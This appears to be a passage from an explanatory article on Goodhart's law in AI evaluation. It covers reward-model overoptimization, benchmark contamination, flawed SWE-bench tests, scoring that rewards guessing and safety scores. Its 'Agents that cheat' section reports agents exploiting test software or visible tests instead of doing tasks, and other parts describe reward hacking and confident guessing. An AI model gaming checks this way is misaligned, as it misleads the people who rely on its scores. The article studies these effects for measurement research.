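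The next step would have been to repeat the probe throughout training and plot how the information grew. Lam-Muir found that the data couldn't support such a curve, because questions left the sample as soon as the model answered them correctly. Suppose a probe can read the answer to half of the unsolved questions 20% of the time and to the other half 4% of the time, for an average of 12%. If the model then solves the first half, the average falls to 4%, even if the model represents the remaining questions just as it did before.

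A fixed set of questions would have avoided this. Lam-Muir looked for a set with at least two unsolved questions for each of the 40 answers but found none, even across two successive checkpoints. No question remained in the sample for the whole stage. Lam-Muir therefore recorded the course of internal development as "not cleanly evaluable", which leaves open whether the information grew steadily, appeared suddenly or didn't grow at all. As the next experiment, Lam-Muir proposes replacing an intermediate state inside the model and checking whether the answer changes as the replacement predicts.

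## Why does a useful score become misleading once it is selected on?

Most cases so far involved masking. Goodhart effects begin when developers select on a score, usually by keeping the models that do well and discarding the rest.

Central banks ran into the same problem with measures of the money supply. In the early 1970s, they wanted one that would help them control inflation, and each tended to choose the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart describes this in an account reposted online as *Goodhart’s law* (2018). It led him to remark at a conference in Sydney that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous aside and had only limited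 evidence for it.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known wording in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She argued that the more universities expect every student to get a good grade, the less that grade distinguishes one student from another.

The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument about social statistics in the 1970s. According to Campbell's law, the more people base decisions on a statistic, the more pressure they face to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it tracks. One of his examples was a school program in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

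### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that selecting on a score can break its link to a goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from luck. Suppose 100 models would each answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, and all take a 200-question test. Luck alone will typically give the top scorer about 87%. On a new test, that model should get about 80% again. If the models differ in skill, the top score reflects both skill and luck, so it still overstates skill on average. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that no inexact measure can avoid this effect, though a longer test reduces it. With 20,000 questions, the best of the 100 models would score less than 81%.

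In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that holds among ordinary models fails among those with extreme scores. Suppose a safety test contains only dangerous requests and counts every refusal as correct. Among ordinary models, those with higher scores may well be better at recognizing danger. But a model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, gets 100%, and a longer test of the same kind wouldn't change that. Sometimes the relationship was always more complicated than it looked, just as a short stretch of a curve can look straight. In other cases the relationship changes beyond some point, as when the wind is too strong for a gauge to measure accurately.

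*Causal* Goodhart requires someone to intervene, not just select. Models that reason well tend to do well on multiple-choice science exams. If a developer drills a model on the exam's format, its score goes up but its reasoning may not improve. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Those skills had helped the same students do well on two different tests, so changing the skills is likely to weaken the relationship between the two scores.

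*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. Suppose a hospital announces that it will buy the most accurate diagnostic model. A supplier could train its model on leaked test questions. Even without a leak, it could train 50 versions, test them all privately and submit the one with the highest score, which makes the regressional effect worse. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of backfiring incentive a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

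### When the top scorer is still the best choice

How much harm selection does depends on the errors in the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write

$$M = G + \xi$$

where *M* is the score, *G* is the goal and ξ is the error. In most of their analysis, the error is independent of the goal, so good and bad models are equally likely to get a lucky boost.

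Suppose the goal and the error are both normally distributed with mean zero and variances of 1 and 0.25. The correlation between score and goal is then 1/√1.25, or 0.89. The goal accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the score, so a model with score *m* has an expected goal of 0.8*m*. The score overstates the expected goal by a quarter, but a higher score always means a higher expected goal.

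The correlation nevertheless falls as selection gets stricter.

| Models kept | Average score | Average goal | Correlation between score and goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Top 10% | 1.96 | 1.57 | 0.64 |
| Top 1% | 2.98 | 2.38 | 0.53 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.76 | 3.01 | 0.46 |

As with the nearly tied copies of BERT, the score predicts little once the models' scores are close together. Above a high threshold *m*, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.25/*m*, while the goal still has one of √0.2, or 0.45, among models with the same score. For a very high threshold, the correlation is therefore approximately

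$$\frac{0.8 \times 1.25/m}{\sqrt{0.2}} \approx \frac{2.24}{m}$$

The approximation is poor at ordinary thresholds. For the top 0.1% of models, those scoring above 3.46, it gives a correlation of 0.65 when the actual value is 0.46. But the correlation still goes to zero as the threshold rises, while the expected goal keeps rising as 0.8*m*. A weak correlation among the leading models is therefore not evidence that selecting them by score was a mistake.

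### Rare, large errors

A few very large errors can make selection work much less well. Suppose 1,000 models have true skills that average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 5. A test measures skill perfectly, except that ten models, chosen at random, saw the questions in training and score 30 points too high. Those ten score around 80, while the best of the others scores about 66, so the ten nearly always take the top ten places.

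| Models kept, by score | Average skill without a leak | Average skill with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Top 500 | 54 | 54 |
| Top 100 | 59 | 58 |
| Top 50 | 60 | 59 |
| Top 20 | 62 | 57 |
| Top 10 | 63 | 50 |
| Top 1 | 66 | 58 |

With the leak, moderate selection works nearly as well as without it, but picking the top ten is no better than picking ten models at random. The correlation between score and skill across all 1,000 models is still 0.86, almost as high as in the Gaussian case, so a developer can't use it to judge how hard it is safe to select. In the last row, average skill rises again because all ten models got the same 30 points, so the one with the highest score is also the most skilled.

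A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. In a power law, for example, the chance of an error larger than *x* falls only as a power of *x*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a cautious rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between score and goal is 0.99, it can be counterproductive to keep fewer than the top 14% of candidates, and safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the leak example, the minimum under their rule is about 60% of the models, although average skill keeps improving as selection tightens to about the top 5%.

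### Benign, weak and strong effects

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines four outcomes by what happens as the threshold for the score rises toward its highest possible value.

| Outcome | Correlation among selected models | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
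| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

In the Gaussian case, the expected goal keeps rising with the score even if the goal and the error are not independent. If their covariance is *c*, the expected goal rises as (1 + *c*)/(1.25 + 2*c*) times *m*, instead of the 0.8*m* for independent variables. With these variances, that factor is positive for every possible *c*. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the general result for any case in which the goal varies more than the error.

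El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that the goal and the error are independent for their results on heavier tails. If the goal has a much heavier tail than the error, extreme scores mostly come from extremely good models, and there is no Goodhart effect. If the goal is bounded, extreme scores consist mostly of error. Suppose true accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1. Once the threshold passes 1, the average true accuracy of the selected models stays at 0.90. With power-law errors, that average rises at first as the threshold increases, then falls back toward 0.5, the average without any selection. In 2024 they called this a strong Goodhart effect because the correlation among selected models becomes negative. By the 2025 definitions it is weak, because 0.5 isn't the minimum true accuracy.

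Selection can do worse than choosing at random only if the errors depend on the goal. If they are independent, a better model is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any threshold, so the models that pass are at least as good on average as the whole group. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the goal averages 1 and worse items tend to have larger errors. With one choice of settings, the expected goal among items scoring above a threshold *m* approaches 1/*m*², so items scoring above 20 have an average goal of about 0.0025. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct another example in which the expected goal falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

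These constructions prove that strong effects are possible, but not that they are common. Still, a milder version is easy to imagine. If the ten models with leaked questions all had a skill of 40, perhaps because developers of weak models have more reason to cheat, they would score 70 and still usually take the top ten places. The selected models would then be ten points below average in skill.

### What happens near 100%

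The theory describes scores that have no upper limit, but accuracy stops at 100%, so the error in a measured accuracy can't be completely independent of the true accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 50% can gain up to 50 points from a leak, while one with a true accuracy of 99% can gain only one. Weaker models therefore have more room for large errors in their favor, and this kind of dependence makes selection more harmful.

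Wrong labels also matter more when scores are close to 100%. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 30 of them. A model that always gives the true answer scores 97.0%. Another model gets only 95% of new questions right, but it has memorized the key's answers to 800 of the test questions, including the wrong answers. Of the other 200 questions, about 194 have correct labels, and the model gets about 184 of those right, so it scores about 98.4%, higher than the model that is always right. Among models scoring 60%, the same 30 labels would hardly affect the ranking, but any model scoring above 97% must match some of the wrong labels.

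### A reward that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a Goodhart effect in language models as they optimized harder for a proxy. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs of them. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its scores the gold reward. They then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which responses the gold model scored higher.

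They optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against these proxies in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to raise the proxy score. With both methods, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized model's outputs and the original's. For best-of-*n* sampling, this is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward follows

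$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they disappear. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Under the best-of-*n* formula, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at *d* = 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 responses. Choosing among more than that would raise the proxy score but make the chosen response worse on average.

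The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. During reinforcement learning, penalizing the model for moving away from the original gave no better gold reward at the same KL divergence, so in this setup the penalty worked much like stopping early.

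Independent Gaussian errors can't explain the fall in the gold reward, since its expected value would keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues think that extremal Goodhart was mostly responsible. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are usually better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that the formulas might fail for more capable models. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the gold reward and what people want.

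### Does the fall always come?

Too much training on a flawed score does not always lower quality, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes and concludes that quality will eventually fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is always wrong by the same amount still ranks every output correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

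Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often the true reward rises and then falls as agents are trained harder on a proxy. They generated random pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent moves across, and trained agents on the proxies with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on the environments and rewards they sampled, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

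They also explain the pattern geometrically. The behaviors available to an agent form a shape with flat sides, and each reward points in some direction. While the agent is inside the shape, it can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Once the agent reaches a side, it has to move along that side to keep raising the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

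For language models, the amount of data behind the proxy helps determine how much optimization is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log N,\ K)}$$

where *N* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. They proved matching upper and lower bounds, up to a constant factor, for a simplified model with Gaussian rewards. They then tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97–99% of the variation. Once *K* exceeds log *N*, further optimization uses up KL divergence without a matching gain and risks making the model worse. Data also has sharply diminishing returns, because doubling the gain requires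 raising *N* to the fourth power. A developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

A reward model's accuracy can be misleading too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, using the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge as the correct answers. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered directly. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the writers trained with direct judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge in seven of eight matched comparisons.

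With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the main run. A writer trained for the same time with an off-the-shelf version of that judge, which was much less accurate, finished at 542. With the trained direct judge of the same size, the writer's rating peaked at 961. Accuracy on human stories hadn't measured how reliable a judge would remain as a writer changed its stories to get higher scores from it.

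The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning as the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold judge answers directly and was trained by the same method as the direct judges, so it may share some of their preferences. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive overall.

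## What has happened where accuracy became the target?

A high score on a public benchmark can bring customers, investors and attention, so companies that build language models have good reason to train and select models for accuracy. One result is contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. Researchers can look for it by writing a new test of the same kind and checking whether models score lower on it.

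For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write about 1,200 new problems that matched GSM8K in difficulty, a set they named GSM1k. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop further, which suggests memorization. But the relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.6, and even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems. An eight-point error matters much more when comparing models five points apart than models forty points apart.

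Developers can also inflate a model's score by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena is a website that rates models by visitors' votes between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many unreleased versions there and publish only the rating they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions have ratings that vary by luck with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high.

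New votes after the release gradually remove that error, as long as the company releases the version it tested, but they don't remove the effect of picking the version whose style voters like. Style is a real difference between versions, but perhaps not the one leaderboard readers care about.

### Narrow training without leaks

A developer who knows what kind of questions a test will contain can train for them, even if nobody sees the questions in advance. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, treats this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator can test only some of the skills that users need. The developer learns how the evaluator will pick and score tasks, then trains the model with the highest expected score.

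Suppose users need ten skills equally often, and a developer has 100 days to divide among the skills. After *d* days of work on a skill, the model scores 10√*d* on it. A public benchmark tests two of the ten skills.

| Plan | Benchmark score | Average over all ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days on each of the two tested skills | 71 | 14 |
| 10 days on each of the ten skills | 32 | 32 |

The first plan more than doubles the benchmark score but leaves users with a much worse model. The score of 71 correctly measures the two skills, and no question has leaked. Truong and colleagues prove that any fixed, published selection of tasks has this weakness if it leaves out something users need, so in some circumstances the developer's best choice will not be the best model for users.

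Their remedy is to draw a task at random from a private collection. If the developer in the example thinks that all ten skills are equally likely to come up, the first plan has an expected score of 14 and the second 32, so the developer trains broadly. In general, the loss to users compared with the best possible model is at most

$$4B \cdot \text{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi)$$

where μ is how often each task comes up in real use, π̃ is the developer's belief about how likely the evaluator is to test it, and *B* is the most that a change of model can alter the score on one task. TV is total variation, the same measure of distance that researchers use on the output probabilities of compressed models. The bound is loose. Users can't lose more than *B* on average, so it gives no information once the total variation reaches 0.25.

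Random selection can even improve skills the evaluator has never thought of, if the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. A developer who correctly guesses that nobody will test a skill has no reason to work on it.

Secrecy also makes scores noisier. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, a score from one random task has that same standard deviation, while an average over 100 tasks from a large collection brings it down to 2. But each published result reveals which tasks the evaluator used. After *t* rounds with *k* tasks each, the limit on users' loss becomes

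$$4B \cdot \frac{kt}{kt + N}$$

where *N* is the number of possible tasks, assuming the developer's beliefs matched real use at the start. The guarantee weakens as the developer learns what the evaluator tends to test. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to keep adding new kinds of task. New questions of the same kind, such as the ones LiveBench takes from recent sources every month, protect against leaks but not against this sort of specialization.

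The developer in this game cares only about the published score. Real companies also lose customers when a model does badly outside the benchmark, so their incentive to specialize is probably weaker.

Private tests are becoming more common. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing company, publishes an Intelligence Index that is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Tests with private questions or withheld answers now make up 60% of the index. The company also publishes what each benchmark covers and how much it counts, so a developer can still train for those kinds of task.

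### SWE-bench Verified

Contamination and faulty grading contributed to the decline of SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of whether models can write software. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, collected problems that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own change. The change counts as correct if the code then passes tests the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 for the Verified version. Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, described it as one of the best public tests of coding agents, but rated its contamination risk as high and noted that it contains mostly simple bug fixes in well-known projects.

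OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. The best published result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. As it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

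In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular detail that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

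The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because they were hard. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If the rest are sound, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The leading model scored 80.9%, which left it little room to improve without passing flawed problems.

A model can pass a flawed problem if it has seen the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter appeared around version 4.1 of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen over the previous six months.

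OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given some away, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for leaked answers and manually reviewed the ones it published.

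This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the test, but it doesn't show how much of their scores came from memory, and OpenAI gives no estimate. OpenAI's conclusion that further gains no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work therefore goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The narrower claim, that a difference of a few points near 80% is nearly impossible to interpret, is well supported. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although it also gives Epoch AI's earlier estimate that the error rate is only 5–10%.

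OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit assisted by AI agents judged 27.4% of the problems broken, and a separate review by engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Even by the lower estimate, a model that passed only the sound problems would score at most 72.6%, so the leading model must have passed some of the broken ones. It may have guessed or remembered unstated requirements, or passed tests weak enough to accept an incomplete fix.

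### Would anyone use the code?

Passing the tests is itself a proxy for writing a change that a project would accept. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores. About half of the changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to accept.

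The maintainers objected to poor style, damage elsewhere in the code and sometimes a failure to fix the problem. METR doesn't take this as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had a single attempt, while human programmers usually get to revise their work after a review. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025.

METR's data help to separate masking from a Goodhart effect. If developers' pursuit of the benchmark were making it a worse measure of useful code, the gap between test scores and maintainers' approval rates should grow over time. Approval rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The data are strong evidence that the score overstated usefulness throughout, but only weak evidence that the overstatement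 grew.

Newer benchmarks are designed to measure directly whether a code change would be accepted. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 private tasks and grades each change by whether a maintainer would merge it. It now counts for 15% of Artificial Analysis' index.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Accuracy gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same mark, zero. A model that is 25% sure of an answer therefore expects to gain a quarter of a point by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. If a wrong answer costs three points instead, the same guess is worth

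$$0.25 \times 1 - 0.75 \times 3 = -2$$

and the model should decline to answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence. Some errors are hard to avoid in the first stage of training, because facts such as a stranger's birthday follow no pattern a model could learn. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But developers choose training methods by their effect on benchmark scores, and nine of the ten influential benchmarks the paper reviewed gave no credit for admitting doubt. On such tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure.

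They propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t*, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.75 gives the penalty of three points. Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. Someone looking for ideas may want a guess that is 30% likely to be right, while a pharmacist checking a dose doesn't.

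Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge with 3,000 questions, reports guessing separately. Its net score, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. A model that gets 90% of questions right and the other 10% wrong therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%, though only 10% of its answers are false.

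In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks that model second in accuracy on the same test. The published figures can also be used to calculate how three leading models would rank under different scoring rules. The results are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

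| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 54 | 44 |

On accuracy, Fable 5.1 is nine points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. If each wrong answer loses one point, it is eight points behind, and if each loses three, it is 42 behind. The last column is calculated as if the models would answer the same questions under the three-point penalty, but a model that knew about the penalty might decline more often.

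Guessing was more extreme a year earlier. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that the most accurate of 40 models was right 53% of the time but had a hallucination rate of 88%. Only four models had a positive net score, so nearly all the others gave more wrong answers than right ones.

The incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe is real, but it doesn't determine how often a model guesses, since Google's two models were ranked on much the same leaderboards as GPT-6.2 Astra. The spread in rates also doesn't prove that accuracy scoring caused the guessing. A stronger test would train copies of one model under different scoring rules and compare how often they guess on new questions.

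Penalizing wrong answers also creates a target. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero, which is why Artificial Analysis counts both accuracy and hallucinations in its index, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and the share of non-hallucinations 5%. Suppose that, in every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 correctly answered one that it now declines. The gain in accuracy would add 0.10 points to its index score. But the questions it doesn't answer correctly would fall from 32 to 31, and 22 of them would still be wrong answers, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71% and subtract 0.11 points. On these rounded figures, knowing more would slightly lower its score. The simple net score doesn't have this problem, because every added right answer raises it by the same amount.

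### Agents that cheat

When a model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools, it can also raise its score by cheating, for example by looking up the answer or changing whatever checks the work. Epoch AI blocks network access during SWE-bench Verified and deletes each project's later history, where a model could otherwise find the human fix. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a METR report of leading models that exploited the testing software or the visible test cases instead of doing the task. It presents these as examples from particular setups, not as an estimate of how common cheating is.

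A cheating agent can get the same score as a more capable honest one. Suppose an agent can honestly complete half of its tasks, and cheating always passes the automatic check. If the agent cheats on 40% of the tasks it can't complete, its measured accuracy is 70%, the same as an honest agent that can complete 70% of the tasks.

### The case for headline scores

None of this makes benchmark scores meaningless. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, including ones that test quite different skills. A simple way to describe this is

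$$\text{score}_{ij} = a_j + b_j g_i + s_{ij}$$

where $g_i$ is the general ability of model *i*, $a_j$ and $b_j$ describe how hard benchmark *j* is and how strongly it depends on general ability, and $s_{ij}$ is whatever is particular to that model on that benchmark. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that a single dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among dozens of models on a set of standard benchmarks. If most benchmarks reflect one general factor, a developer can't easily fake a lead across all of them by training for one.

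Model rankings also tend to stay similar on new questions. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions of its knowledge test and found a correlation of 0.991. The average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so there is no sign that leaks raised scores overall. Together with the good results of leading models on GSM1k, this is solid evidence that contamination doesn't explain most of the differences between models.

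Comparing scores on public and private questions can rule out the leaks that Zhang and colleagues looked for, but not the specialization that Truong and colleagues describe. Both sets of questions have the same format and source, so a model trained narrowly for that kind of question would do well on both. A correlation can also be high even when every score is inflated. If METR's maintainers had rejected exactly half of each model's passing changes, the models would have been ranked correctly, but every score would still have been twice as high as it should be.

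The general factor has more than one possible source. The natural explanation is that larger models with more training data may be better at everything. But companies that can afford to build such models can also afford to prepare for every popular benchmark, which would also make scores rise together. Testing models on new kinds of task can help separate these explanations, which correlations between scores can't do.

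### Close comparisons

Rankings at the top can also be unreliable even when there is a strong general factor. Suppose models' general ability varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each benchmark adds an independent component with a standard deviation of 4. Scores on any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.86 across models. If one model leads another by 20 points on the first benchmark, it has about a 99% chance of leading on the second. If it leads by 2 points, the chance is only 59%.

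Current results fit this pattern. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' index, where GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scores 57, behind Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. But on an early version of a test of how well models understand and plan actions in the physical world, GPT-6.2 Sol scores 78 and Fable 5.2 scores 75. A weak model from 2024 would be unlikely to outscore Fable 5.2 there, but the choice of test can decide the order among the leading models.

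The choice of test can change larger gaps as well. When Artificial Analysis replaced several benchmarks in October 2026, the best model's lead over the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, or will be able to) grew from 3 points to 12. Contamination may have inflated the open-weight models' scores on the older, more public tests. The new tests may also be harder in ways that suit the closed models, or may spread scores out more. We can't distinguish these explanations from the change in the gap alone.

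*EvalSafetyGap* describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 highly saturated, meaning that the top models' scores are too close together to distinguish reliably. Saturation was only somewhat more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those under two (42.9%), so using a newer benchmark doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

Combining benchmarks reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. Epoch AI merges many results into one capability index and lists an uncertainty range for most models. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 128.8 with a range of 124.2 to 130.7, and the version of GPT-4 Turbo released a month earlier scores 127.6 with a range of 123.0 to 128.8. The ranges overlap heavily, so the index alone is weak evidence that GPT-4o was better. The overlap doesn't prove that the two are tied, though, because some of the uncertainty may shift both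 scores together.

These ranges can't account for differences in how people run the tests. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that OpenAI had built around the model and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. When Epoch AI improved the tools and raised the limits in its version of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly for models that hadn't changed. Companies also revise their own figures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate, on its own measure, from 4.2% to 2% a few hours after publishing the launch post. OpenAI said that it had made fixes so the numbers would represent its best estimate of the model's performance.

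If two companies each tested one of the models with their own software, a lead of two or three points is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better. The same lead is stronger evidence if one tester ran both models with the same tools on the same private questions and compared their answers question by question. It is stronger still if the lead also appears on a different kind of task.

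## Can models with the same safety score differ in how safe they are?

Like accuracy, a safety score is usually an average of the marks given to each answer. HarmBench, for example, is a collection of harmful requests. A tester sends them to a model, and a classifier decides whether each answer gives harmful help. The attack success rate is the share of answers that do. Suppose two models each refuse 98 of 100 harmful requests. One complies with two requests for insults, and the other complies with two requests for help with a poisoning. Both score 98% for safety because the average counts every request equally.

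Safety tests can also miss rare failures. A model that gives harmful help once in 1,000 requests and one that does so once in 100,000 will both usually show no failures on a test of 320 requests, although the first fails a hundred times as often.

Refusing is also only part of being safe, as Anthropic discussed in a post on safety tests that Ryan covers in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that declined every question about suicide would score well but fail a person in crisis who needs support. Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests and testing longer conversations, since a model that handles the first message well may handle the fifth badly.

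Developers can fix these problems by writing better tests. It is harder to know what to do if two models behave equally well on a good test but differ internally.

### Same refusals, different histories

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this by building pairs of models from Qwen1.5 language models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave one copy of each model safety training on 1,000 prompts with safe responses. They trained another copy on harmful responses to the same prompts, then gave it the same safety training. They did this three times at each size.

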